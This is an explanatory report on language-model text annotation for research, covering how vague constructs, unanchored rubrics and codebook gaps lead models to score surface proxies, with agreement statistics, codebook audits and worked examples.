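# Underspecified constructs and rubrics in language-model annotation: surface proxies and behavioural anchors

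## How language models code text, and what can go wrong

Annotation means assigning a label or score to a text according to instructions. Social scientists have done this for decades and usually call it "coding". Readers go through speeches, news reports or interviews and record whether each one mentions a topic or how strongly it expresses an attitude, and researchers then analyse the records statistically. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do this coding. A researcher writes the instructions in ordinary language, sends them to the model with each text, and collects the answers.

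Suppose a researcher wants to know how good the idea is in each of several thousand startup pitches. Reading them all would take months, so the researcher asks a model to rate every pitch from 1 to 5. People already do something similar. *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI* (2025) gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 31 pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank* and asked whether an investor should fund each startup. *DealsFlow* (Tang, Carson and colleagues, 2026) describes a British early-stage fund that has a model rate pitch decks from 0 to 100 in six categories, including founders, market and traction. Errors in such ratings are hard to spot because nobody can look up the true quality of an idea.

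### What goes into the prompt

The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. For the pitches, it would probably open with a role ("you are an experienced early-stage investor"), followed by the instructions. These are a codebook if the researcher wants labels, or a rubric of criteria and score levels if the researcher wants scores. A codebook contains definitions, inclusion and exclusion rules, and examples that tell an annotator which label to assign. The pitch follows the instructions, and then the permitted answers, in this case a single digit from 1 to 5.

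Some researchers break the prompt down further. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies and used the same seven-part template for each:

- a role, to set the expertise and stance the model should adopt;
- the topic;
- a short description of the study and its data, which helps when a text refers to the topic only indirectly;
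- a definition of the category, so that the model applies the researchers' meaning rather than the everyday one;
- rules for "yes", "no" and borderline cases, which fix where the category ends;
- the wording of the label, with synonyms and related expressions;
- an instruction to reason step by step.

Under the rules for "negative campaigning", for instance, the annotator answers "yes" if a message attacks the opponent's record or competence and "no" if it only promotes the sender. Neutral mentions of the opponent count as borderline.

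The *Shark Tank* prompt contained only a transcript, a request for reasons and advice, and two permitted answers, "deal" and "no deal". It had no rubric, so the model had to supply its own standard for what makes a startup worth funding.

### How the model arrives at a label

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. For a given pitch, the digit "4" might get a probability of 0.55 and "3" might get 0.30, with the other digits sharing the rest. At a temperature setting of zero, the software picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable tokens more often. The score in the researcher's spreadsheet is therefore one draw from a distribution, and the spreadsheet does not show how probable the other scores were.

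In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same pair of business models 100 times with an identical prompt. GPT-4o's probability of choosing the first one ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. This spread persisted even at temperature zero, which they attributed to hardware and rounding effects. The first business model was always the more likely choice, so the variation would not have changed the label at temperature zero. It could change the label when two business models are nearly tied.

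The model computes these probabilities from every part of the prompt. When Camuffo and colleagues changed the role from investor to environmental activist and asked again which business model was more likely to succeed, the answers moved by 69 percentage points. This is not obviously an error, since they had asked for a judgement from the activist's viewpoint. Nakamura and colleagues found that role assignment made relatively little difference to agreement with human coders once the codebook was clear, and that explicit classification rules mattered more. The two results are compatible, because a role that only gives the model some expertise is a smaller change than one that gives it different interests.

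### Constructs, reliability and validity

A construct is a property that a researcher wants to measure but must infer from the text because it cannot be observed directly, such as idea quality, toxicity or moral rhetoric. Most constructs start as loose everyday notions. A "good idea" for a startup could mean one that is original, profitable or feasible, or one that meets a real need, and a pitch can do well on one of these and badly on another. The researcher has to decide what the construct means and then turn that meaning into instructions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes the codebook or rubric as the bridge between the construct and the prompt.

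Labels are reliable to the extent that repeated or independent annotations of the same text agree. To check this with human coders, researchers usually have several people label the same texts. With a model, they can rerun the same prompt, reword it, or switch to another model. Rewording needs particular care because the same instruction can be phrased in many ways. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) treats agreement across phrasings as a separate "inter-prompt reliability" and warns that researchers could cherry-pick by trying several prompts and keeping the one whose results they like best.

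Validity is the extent to which labels measure what they are said to measure. Labels can be reliable without being valid. For example, a rule that scores each pitch by its word count returns the same score every time, but it measures length. Validity does require reliability, because a score that changes from one run to the next cannot track a fixed property of the pitch. In practice, there is often a trade-off between the two. Nakamura and colleagues point out that mechanical rules such as counting keywords are easy to replicate but usually miss part of the concept, whereas a holistic judgement captures more of it but leaves more room for readers to differ.

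Researchers cannot observe the construct, so they mostly check validity by comparing the model's labels with reference labels, which human annotators assigned to a sample of the same texts. Reference labels can also be wrong. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) list three explanations for a mismatch between model and reference: the model failed to apply a clear rule, the codebook does not settle the case, or the reference label is ambiguous or inconsistent with the codebook. The remedies differ, and researchers cannot tell from an overall agreement score which one they need.

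### Measuring agreement

Four statistics appear throughout this literature. A simplified version of the pitch task illustrates them: a human expert and a model each sort 20 pitches into "good idea" and "not good". The counts below come from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), where two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal.

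| | Model: good | Model: not good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: good | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Expert: not good | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model's label matches the reference label. Here it is 17 out of 20, or 85%.

F1 measures performance on one category at a time. It combines precision (the share of pitches the model labelled good that the expert also labelled good) with recall (the share of pitches the expert labelled good that the model also labelled good). The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is 6/9 and recall is 6/6, which gives an F1 of 0.80.

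Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by luck. The expert calls 30% of the pitches good and the model calls 45% good. If both handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on "good" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 and on "not good" with probability 0.70 × 0.55, or about 0.52 in total. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was achievable beyond chance:

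κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement, as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing data. For the 20 pitches, alpha is also about 0.69.

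Correcting for chance can greatly change how much two models appear to agree. In one comparison by Camuffo and colleagues, a Google model chose the first of two business models every time, and a newer Google model chose it 75% of the time. The two agreed in 75% of cases, but their kappa was zero, because a model that always gives the same answer will match any other model that often gives it. For scores rather than categories, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more heavily. If an expert rated a pitch 1, a rating of 5 would count as a much larger disagreement than a rating of 2.

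Perfect agreement is a poor standard for these numbers, because people do not reach it either. Nakamura and colleagues had three doctoral students label the same texts as 13 models. In the seven studies where the students agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except an old, small one agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the students' alpha fell to 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The students had no training or practice on the tasks, so a properly trained team would probably have agreed more. Tai and Li describe a codebook on how politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

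Business ideas seem even harder to rate consistently. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected about 3,100 expert scores for some 300 product ideas, on six dimensions such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. The experts all had at least five years' experience in their field and used the same level-by-level rubric. Their alpha was often close to zero and sometimes negative, although they agreed more on which ideas were broadly stronger. Models given only the rubric also agreed with the experts at close to chance level on many dimensions. For the researcher with the pitches, a low kappa against one expert could therefore reflect a bad model, a vague rubric or an expert whose colleagues would have disagreed too.

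A high kappa between the experts and the model would not show that their scores measure the intended construct, because confident prose could sway both and make their scores agree.

### Where researchers and companies use such labels

Papers in leading social science journals have started to use model-made labels as data. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers from eight flagship journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept, in 50 tasks. In most cases the labels fed into the paper's main analysis. In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase and never defined it for the model. One team, for example, asked whether a post was offensive without explaining what counted as offensive. Only four tasks came with detailed inclusion and exclusion criteria. The papers reported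 no validation for eight of the tasks.

Automated scoring has a longer history in education. The first essay-scoring system, Project Essay Grade, dates from 1966 and predicted human grades from word count, sentence length and punctuation. Its designers deliberately chose these surface features, which are properties of the wording itself. Language models need no such list, but *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), which reviews 65 studies, concludes that their agreement with human raters depends heavily on context. The scoring of children's short answers has been studied intensively, and *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pools 890 agreement results on just ten test questions.

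AI developers and researchers also use models to judge the output of other models ("LLM-as-a-judge"). In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two models applied a nine-dimension rubric to 8,930 AI-written replies to people seeking emotional support, and the researchers checked the scores against those of clinically trained raters. Few teams could afford to have clinicians read that many replies. But model judges are far from reliable. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports substantial noise even among advanced models when they check whether research and coding agents have met fine-grained criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a simple predictor that saw only the text of the rubric, and never the response being judged, guessed the judge's verdict more often than chance. This may be partly because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

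*DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gives startups numeric scores so that venture capital funds can decide which to look at first. Tang and colleagues warn that a model scoring pitch decks directly will tend to inflate the scores of those written in promotional language.

### The claim about vague rubrics

Camuffo and colleagues, business strategy researchers at Bocconi University, offer a general account of this kind of failure. They distinguish five sources of instability in model annotation, the first of which is how the researcher specifies the construct and the rubric. They argue that if the construct is vague, or the rubric has no behavioural anchors, the model will score "surface proxies—such as fluency or promotional language" instead of the property the researcher had in mind. A behavioural anchor is a concrete description or example that defines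 one point on a scale. For the pitches, an anchor for a score of 4 might be "names a specific group of customers and shows that they already pay for a worse solution".

This account combines three claims, which call for different kinds of evidence.

1. **Vague instructions invite substitution.** A model that has to rate "idea quality" without further guidance will score something easier that tends to accompany it, such as polished writing. Testing this requires texts in which the idea and the writing come apart. Camuffo and colleagues rely on an experiment in which the model answered differently when they asked for the better idea and when they asked for the better-written text.
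2. **Anchored scales dealt with this problem in human rating.** Here they point to behaviourally anchored rating scales, which define each score with concrete examples and go back to a 1963 paper by the psychologists Smith and Kendall. The relevant evidence is about people, and most of it is much older than language models.
3. **Anchors can do the same for models.** This is an argument by analogy. To test it, a researcher would have a model score the same texts with and without anchors, keep the rest of the prompt fixed, and check whether the influence of surface features shrinks.

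Any one of these claims could be true without the others. Anchors might have helped human raters for reasons unrelated to surface features, for instance by getting supervisors to agree on what the job involves. A model might also still give polished prose higher scores when it has a well-anchored rubric.

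## What codebooks and rubrics leave unstated

Instructions are underspecified when the researcher has an intended label or score for a text but the instructions do not determine it. The first of Camuffo and colleagues' three claims begins with the point that the model then has to decide on some other basis. A codebook might, for example, leave a category undefined, or define it well but never mention a similar category.

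### From concept to score

*Measurement Validity*, by the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), describes four levels of measurement. The first is the background concept, which is everything people associate with a word such as "democracy" or "protest". The second is the systematised concept, the specific formulation a researcher chooses from those meanings, usually with an explicit definition. The third is the indicators, which are procedures for scoring or classifying cases, and the fourth is the scores. Adcock and Collier call the steps between these levels conceptualisation, operationalisation and scoring.

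For the startup pitches, the background concept is "a good idea". The researcher might systematise it as "a product that solves a problem which identifiable customers already pay to reduce". The indicator would be a rubric listing what a pitch must contain to earn each score from 1 to 5, and the scores are the digits the model returns.

Researchers also revise a definition after seeing the scores it produces. Adcock and Collier give the example of scholars who defined democracy by its electoral procedures. Some Latin American countries scored high under this definition even though their elected governments had little authority over the military, so some of the scholars added the requirement that elected governments have effective power to govern.

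The systematised concept also makes it possible to say that a score is wrong. Suppose someone objects that Mexico before 2000 did not deserve 5 out of 10 for democracy. They might mean that the indicator captures the researcher's definition badly, or that the definition is a poor account of democracy. Adcock and Collier treat only the first objection as a matter of measurement validity. A researcher who never wrote a definition has nothing to compare the scores with, and so cannot tell the two objections apart.

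### Four gaps

The most basic gap occurs when instructions name a construct without defining it. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2026) treat the label alone ("Is this a protest?"), a general dictionary entry, and a stipulative definition, which fixes what the word means in one study, as three kinds of definition. They compared the stipulative definitions in four real codebooks: ACE, from a programme for extracting information from text; ACLED, a hand-coded dataset on conflict and protest; CAMEO, a scheme used for several machine-coded datasets; and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which records protests in the United States.

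| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence by protesters | Included | Excluded | Included as a subclass | Included |
| Minimum size | "A large number" | Three people | None | None |
| Online protest | Probably excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned | Included |
| Labour strike | Included | Excluded unless there is also a demonstration | Included as a subclass | Not recorded, for lack of resources |
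| Hunger strike | Not mentioned | Excluded | Included as a subclass | Not mentioned |

The sentence "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" would therefore get different labels under different codebooks. Each of the four serves a different purpose, so none is more accurate than the others. But a model given only the word "protest" has no way to determine which one the researcher intended. As the table shows, even detailed codebooks don't cover some cases.

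A codebook can also fail to distinguish a category from a similar one. Tai and Li found this problem in BFRS, a codebook for sorting news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. Its definition of assassination requires that the attacker deliberately targeted the victim. But under a later clarification, which does not repeat this condition, annotators should use the label when a body is found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. Many unexplained killings fit that description. The codebook also has an "Other" category for events that fit nowhere else, but includes little guidance on when to use it. A language model labelled 30% of the "Other" reports in Tai and Li's development sample as assassinations.

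Rubrics can also leave their score levels undefined. Given only the instruction "rate idea quality from 1 to 5", an annotator knows only which end of the scale is better. Two annotators could agree completely about a pitch, and one could still give it a 3 and the other a 4. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RIFT, a taxonomy of nine ways a rubric can fail, developed from expert critiques of 85 rubrics. RIFT includes this problem as Subjective Language, with the example of a rubric that awards up to ten points if a summary "is clear and sufficiently detailed". A separate category, Ungrounded Verification, covers criteria that are clearly worded but that the annotator lacks the means to check. For example, "Totals are correct" is a clear criterion for a set of 30 invoices, but it is of little use without the right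 totals.

Defining a rubric's levels helps only if the definitions are good enough. In Hirota and colleagues' study of business ideas, the rubric defined each level, but the experts still did not agree.

The last gap is a missing rule for combining criteria. A pitch might be highly original but obviously unworkable. If the rubric requires a single score for originality, feasibility and demand, the annotator has to decide how much each counts, and may decide differently for the next pitch. RIFT calls a criterion Non-Atomic when it bundles several requirements without a rule for partial credit.

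Writing down the weights closes this gap, but the weights can be wrong. Aich and colleagues call this Miscalibrated Weighting and looked for it in 60 rubrics written by human experts for two benchmarks of AI agents. Five experts simulated by GPT-5.5 judged which criteria were essential to each task. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the criteria with more points tended to be less essential. On average, a response could fail the lowest-weighted essential criterion and keep 95% of the score, partly because long rubrics divide their points among many criteria. These figures depend on GPT-5.5's judgments of what is essential, so they are weaker evidence than a human panel would provide. Leaving out a requirement (Missing Criteria, in RIFT) amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

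The other four failure modes are mostly faults in explicit instructions. A rubric can score the wrong thing (Misaligned), require more than the task does (Rigid) or count the same quality twice (Redundant Criteria). It can also be Hackable, meaning that a response can earn top marks through a superficial feature. In Aich and colleagues' example, a recommendation gets full marks for listing at least ten pros and ten cons, whether or not they are relevant. A model that counts the pros and cons is following its instructions correctly, because the rubric's designer has already replaced the construct with a proxy.

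To test whether a model can find such faults by reading the rubric, Aich and colleagues damaged the 60 rubrics in known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, if there was one. It was right for 56.7% of the 540 damaged and intact rubrics, but it recognised only 18% of the intact ones as sound and missed every case of Ungrounded Verification. A simple statistical classifier identified 75% of the faults, but it compared each damaged rubric with the original. A researcher who has just written a vague rubric has no intact version to compare it with.

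### Why a model does not ask

Human coders used to expose many of these gaps. Early in a coding project, they would ask whether labour strikes count as protests, or how many people have to be present. The researcher then had to decide and add the answers to the codebook. Halterman and Keith argue that language models don't force researchers to make these decisions, and they call the result "silent failure". A model has learned ordinary meanings of "protest" from its training text, so it can produce a plausible label without any definition. The prompt also usually restricts the output to a label, so the model can't ask questions.

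The 2025 version of Halterman and Keith's paper includes one of Halterman's own earlier studies among its examples. That study used a language model to find reports of police inaction during communal violence in India. It asked whether the police had failed to "intervene" but did not define the term. Such examples, like Desai and colleagues' survey of journal papers, show that researchers skip definitions. Halterman and Keith did not test how often a model would point out a missing definition if the prompt invited it to.

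### What an incomplete codebook does to a study's results

Wrong labels can arise in two ways, according to Halterman and Keith. In a scoring error, the codebook is clear and the annotator misapplies it. In a conceptualisation error, the codebook omits something the researcher meant, and even an annotator who follows it perfectly assigns the wrong label. (They use "conceptualisation" for everything that goes into writing the codebook, so the word covers more than it does for Adcock and Collier.)

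They used simulations to show how the second kind of error affects a study's conclusions. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether peaceful protests increase the vote against a government. Halterman and Keith generated data in which the answer is known:

Z = β₀ + 1·D − 5·V + β₂X + ε

Z is the vote against the government. D is 1 if there was a peaceful protest and 0 otherwise, and V is 1 if the event was violent. X is another characteristic of the region, such as how urban it is, and ε is random noise. The true effect of a peaceful protest is 1. The complete codebook excludes violent events, so its labels match D. The incomplete codebook does not mention violence, so annotators label an event as a protest if either D or V is 1.

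Halterman and Keith ran 250 simulations. In each, a simulated model labelled 10,000 documents with random errors, at rates from 20% down to zero. A simulated expert, who applied the codebook without mistakes, also labelled 1,000 of the documents. Halterman and Keith then corrected the estimates with design-based supervised learning, a statistical method that uses the expert's labels to remove the effect of the model's errors.

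Suppose the model labels 22% of all articles as protests. In the sample that the expert also read, the model's percentage is 4 points higher than the expert's. With a simple percentage like this, the correction is to subtract the difference, which gives an estimate of 18%.

With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates centred on the true effect, and a more accurate model made them more precise. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates were biased at every error rate, including zero. The correction could not remove this bias because the expert and the model used the same codebook and both labelled riots as protests, which left no difference between their labels to subtract. Greater accuracy could not remove it either, because even a perfectly accurate model would reproduce the incomplete codebook's labels.

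The size of the bias is less clear. In the published settings, 5% of events are violent and about 14% are peaceful protests, so roughly a quarter of the events that the incomplete codebook counts as protests are violent. Weighting the two effects by these shares gives 0.743 × 1 − 0.257 × 5 ≈ −0.54, which would make peaceful protests appear to help the government. But the paper's plotted estimates are all positive, which suggests that the simulations used a weaker effect of violence than the printed −5. The discrepancy does not affect the argument about correction and accuracy.

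The simulations contain no texts and no language model, and the bias follows from how Halterman and Keith constructed the data. The simulations are therefore best read as proof that the problem can occur. Its importance in a real study depends on how many events the codebook puts in the wrong category and how differently those events affect the outcome.

No codebook can cover every case, so Halterman and Keith suggest two standards for judging whether one is complete enough. It should address every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant, and two experts who work separately with only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. They admit the second standard is demanding. Adding more rules also makes the instructions longer, and models can become less accurate when instructions are very long.

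### Auditing a codebook

The codebook on credit-claiming after European summits had an alpha of 0.78 among trained coders but only about 0.43 among outsiders, so it falls well short of the second standard. Tai and Li suggest that the original team did not write down some of the conventions it had settled on. Like the outside coders, a language model has only the written codebook to work from.

Tai and Li propose an audit that uses a model's errors to find such omissions before the main annotation begins. It has five steps:

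1. Run the model on a development sample that has reference labels, and calculate precision, recall and F1 for each category. The audit flags the category with the lowest F1 if it is clearly worse than the next one, and the category with the largest gap between precision and recall if the gap is clearly different from zero.
2. Tabulate the reference labels against the model's labels to see which categories the model confuses.
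3. Read five to ten of the affected documents for each pattern of errors, and decide what caused it.
4. Revise only those entries in which the same repairable fault recurs in most of the documents, one entry at a time.
5. Test each version of the codebook on held-out documents, which played no part in the earlier steps.

The third step has four possible outcomes. If the codebook clearly supports the reference label, the model made an error. If it clearly supports the model's label, or if similar documents have different reference labels, the problem is with the reference labels. If the codebook is unclear but the researchers can clarify it without changing what they want to measure, the codebook has a repairable defect. If they could settle the case only by inventing a new criterion, Tai and Li call it a substantive issue and leave it to experts in the subject.

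They tried the audit on both codebooks with Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. For BFRS, they rewrote the entry for "Other" to state when to use the category, and added the missing targeting condition to the clarification for assassination. In the credit-claiming codebook, one rule classified statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as merely descriptive, which contradicted another rule that allowed politicians to claim credit for future actions. The revised rule treats such a statement as descriptive only if it credits no specific actor.

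The F1 scores on held-out documents (1,045 for BFRS and 321 for credit-claiming) changed as follows:

| Codebook | Category | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFRS | Other | 0.429 | 0.535 |
| BFRS | Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| BFRS | Riot | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| BFRS | Average of all twelve | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| Credit-claiming | Credit-sharing | 0.589 | 0.653 |
| Credit-claiming | Credit-claiming | 0.709 | 0.748 |
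| Credit-claiming | Blame-shifting | 0.682 | 0.711 |
| Credit-claiming | Descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 |
| Credit-claiming | Average of all four | 0.651 | 0.679 |

The improvements are modest and mostly where Tai and Li expected them. The gain for assassination is small and could be due to chance. Riot improved, although nobody had edited its entry, because the model put fewer riots into "Other". The average for BFRS hardly changed, so a researcher looking only at the average would have missed the effect of the revision.

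The codebook entry for government attacks on civilians, one of the weakest BFRS categories, stayed unchanged. The audit had flagged it, but the documents showed that nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels. A researcher could probably have raised the F1 by rewording the entry until the model reproduced these labels, without measuring the category any better.

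Tai and Li repeated the work with a second model, Google's Gemma-4-31B. The BFRS revisions helped this model too, which suggests that they fixed a real fault in the text. The credit-claiming revision did not produce the same gains. A further revision based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's F1 for credit-sharing by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average by 0.035. Some revisions therefore compensate for one model's tendencies rather than fix the text.

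The audit also depends on one subjective step, reading a handful of documents. A higher F1 shows that the revised wording reproduces the reference labels better, but Tai and Li caution that this does not mean the wording measures the construct better. They say that having people apply both versions independently would be a stronger test.

### People and models stumble over the same texts

Nakamura and colleagues have some evidence that a clearer codebook improves agreement. Deciding whether a text dealt with an adversary's domestic politics was one of the least reliable tasks in the 14 studies they replicated. The three doctoral students, who are also the paper's authors, agreed with an alpha of about 0.27. They then revised the codebook, adding clearer definitions, more explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. When they coded the same texts again, their alpha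 rose to about 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed with them more, several at 0.54 to 0.64.

Part of the increase among the students could come from having written the new rules and seen the texts before. But the revised codebook also improved coding by crowd workers, who had done neither. Nakamura and colleagues had put together the original codebook from the published article, with help from GPT-5.5, so its gaps reflect what the article left out and may not have been in the original study's instructions.

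Two small, older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the revised codebook. Nakamura and colleagues think the longer instructions may have been too complex for them. For such models, filling a gap in the codebook can cause more scoring errors than it prevents.

This experiment is part of a larger argument that models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as coders, meaning their labels follow the same patterns when they use the same codebook. Nakamura and colleagues show that students and models not only had similar levels of agreement but also had trouble with the same texts. For each pair of students, they checked how often each model matched a third student. In the seven more reliable studies, the models matched the third student on about 89% of texts where the pair agreed and 66% where the pair disagreed. In the seven less reliable studies, the figures were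 81% and 65%.

The models also disagreed more with one another on these texts. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes". It is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the more reliable studies, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the students were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that divided them, which is about what an 11-to-2 split among the 13 models would give.

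Specialists had the same difficulty. Five political scientists who work on the relevant topics each coded 20 texts from two of the studies. They agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models were most divided. The sample is small, but the result makes it less likely that the disagreements were simply due to the students' lack of expertise.

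Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label should not automatically win when a person and a model disagree. This is reasonable for people who have only the codebook, but it applies less clearly to a trained team. The two alphas for the credit-claiming codebook suggest that trained coders can share knowledge that the written text lacks. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately prevented such sharing by forbidding the students to discuss difficult cases. As with any agreement score, the person and the model may also agree because they rely on the same proxy.

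### Gaps, ambiguous texts and model errors

Disagreement between annotators can come from a gap in the codebook, an ambiguous text or a model's error.

When a codebook is underspecified, the researcher has an answer in mind and can add it, as with the missing condition for assassination. Once the rule is written down, both people and capable models should agree more.

If the text itself is ambiguous, a clearer codebook may not help. The statement "we are in talks with several hospitals" in a pitch does not show whether any hospital wants to buy the product, however carefully the rubric defines demand. Instructing annotators to score all such pitches as showing no demand would raise agreement, but some of the scores would be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues prefer to report the uncertainty in the results. If 30% of texts clearly belong to a category and another 10% are ambiguous, the researcher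 reports that the share lies between 30% and 40%.

A model can also fail to apply a clear rule. The remedy is then a better model or a simpler prompt, and further edits to the codebook may make things worse. Such an error can look like a gap in the codebook, particularly if the model uses the everyday meaning of a label instead of the definition in the prompt. Experiments that swap label definitions detect this more directly.

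Comparing several models is an easy way to find texts that deserve attention, though it does not show which of the three causes led to a disagreement. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to use such disagreements to improve the instructions. Two experts had spent six months developing a codebook for tutoring sessions. The study took the earliest version, had six models apply it to 6,595 utterances, and selected those on which the models disagreed strongly. Experts labelled some of these and explained their reasons, and a model rewrote the codebook accordingly. Models using the rewritten codebook matched the experts' consensus labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for models using the codebook that had taken six months.

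In another version of the experiment, a model wrote questions about the unclear cases and the experts answered them, much as a researcher would answer a human coder. The best result was 60.5%. Two automatic methods that revised the instructions without expert input did worse than the unrevised early codebook. This fits the idea that the codebook lacked decisions that only the experts could make.

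Searching for disagreement, however, finds a gap only if the models fill it in different ways. If every model takes "protest" to include riots, they will all agree, and so will a human coder who makes the same assumption. The labels will then look reliable even though the researcher meant to exclude riots.

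## When a model scores something other than the construct

When a codebook or rubric leaves a gap, the model may fill it with a different meaning of the construct, as when it counts riots as protests. It may also make a surface-proxy substitution, scoring a feature of the wording that tends to accompany the construct, such as polish, length or an upbeat tone. This substitution can happen even under clear instructions, if the model follows the easier feature instead of the rule.

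### Two conditions

In the startup example, a model has substituted polish for idea quality if both of these hold:

- Its score changes when the writing becomes more or less polished and the idea stays the same.
- Its score changes too little when the idea becomes better or worse and the polish stays the same.

Scores differ too little when the gap between them is smaller than the rubric requires. For example, if two ideas are two levels apart on the rubric, equally polished pitches for them should get scores about two points apart.

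In a standard 1995 account of validity in psychological testing, Samuel Messick called these two faults construct-irrelevant variance and construct under-representation. Scores have construct-irrelevant variance if they differ because of something outside the construct. They under-represent the construct if they miss part of what it covers. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) applies Messick's standards to language models that code text. Messick's terms are broader than surface-proxy substitution, in which both faults occur together and the irrelevant influence is a feature of the wording. Construct-irrelevant variance can come from anything outside the construct, including the order of the answer options.

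To check for both, a researcher can write four versions of a pitch, each combining a good or weak idea with polished or rough prose. The table shows invented scores from four coders.

| Coder | Good idea, polished | Good idea, rough | Weak idea, polished | Weak idea, rough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the idea | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Scores the idea, with a bonus for polish | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scores only polish | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
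| Gives every pitch the same score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The coder who adds a bonus is biased but still scores good ideas two points above weak ones. The coder who gives every pitch a 3 misses the construct but doesn't score anything else in its place. Only the coder who scores polish meets both conditions. Real models probably fall between these rows, so substitution is a matter of degree.

### Errors and judgements that look similar

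Random error also makes scores less sensitive to the construct. A coder who picked scores by rolling a die would not distinguish good ideas from weak ones, but would not favour polished pitches either. Averaging many runs removes most random error but does not correct substitution, because a preference for polish shifts the score in the same direction on every run.

Using a cue is not necessarily a mistake, since a coder has only the text to go on. Pita describes a study in which GPT-4 identified writers' political affiliation from their social media messages with 93% accuracy, partly by using indirect cues such as Bible quotations. A Bible quotation is reasonable evidence of the writer's party, but it is a proxy if the aim is to label whether the message argues for a conservative policy. For some constructs, the wording is nearly all there is to measure. Pita's example is the polarity of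 sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), which depends mostly on evaluative words.

An experiment by Camuffo and colleagues shows how hard it can be to decide whether a cue is legitimate. They asked which of two business models was more likely to succeed, and added a sentence saying that a named person backed "this model". Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk instead of an unknown person shifted the answers by about 13 percentage points. Camuffo and colleagues treat this as contamination by prestige, but a famous backer brings money and publicity, which could make a startup more likely to succeed. The cue would be much harder to defend if they had asked which business model was the better idea.

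A model may also measure a different but defensible version of the construct. Suppose the researcher uses "good idea" to mean a profitable one, but the model scores originality. The model's scores will differ from the researcher's, but they will still depend on the content of the idea, so rewriting the pitch in better prose will not change them. A clearer definition should fix this, but it might not correct a model that has learned to favour polished writing.

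### How a proxy can earn a high kappa

Suppose a researcher validates a model on 100 pitches, half of which an expert judged to contain a good idea. The good ideas come in polished pitches and the weak ideas in rough ones, with ten exceptions. The model scores the pitches only on polish.

| | Polished: model says "good" | Rough: model says "not good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good idea | 45 | 5 | 50 |
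| Weak idea | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model labels 90 of the 100 pitches correctly. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.8. Most researchers would be pleased with this result, and they couldn't tell from it that the model ignores the idea.

Now suppose founders start using chatbots to write their pitches, and every pitch becomes polished. Half of the ideas are still good. The model labels every idea good, so it is right 50% of the time, and kappa falls to 0. The model and the prompt haven't changed. The earlier kappa depended on a correlation between polish and good ideas in the validation sample, which the new pitches lack.

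A proxy can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose that 80% of pitches from founders who attended a training programme are polished, compared with 40% of pitches from other founders, and that half of the ideas in each group are good. A model that treats polish as quality will label 80% of the first group's ideas good and 40% of the second group's, and the researcher will report that the programme's founders have far better ideas.

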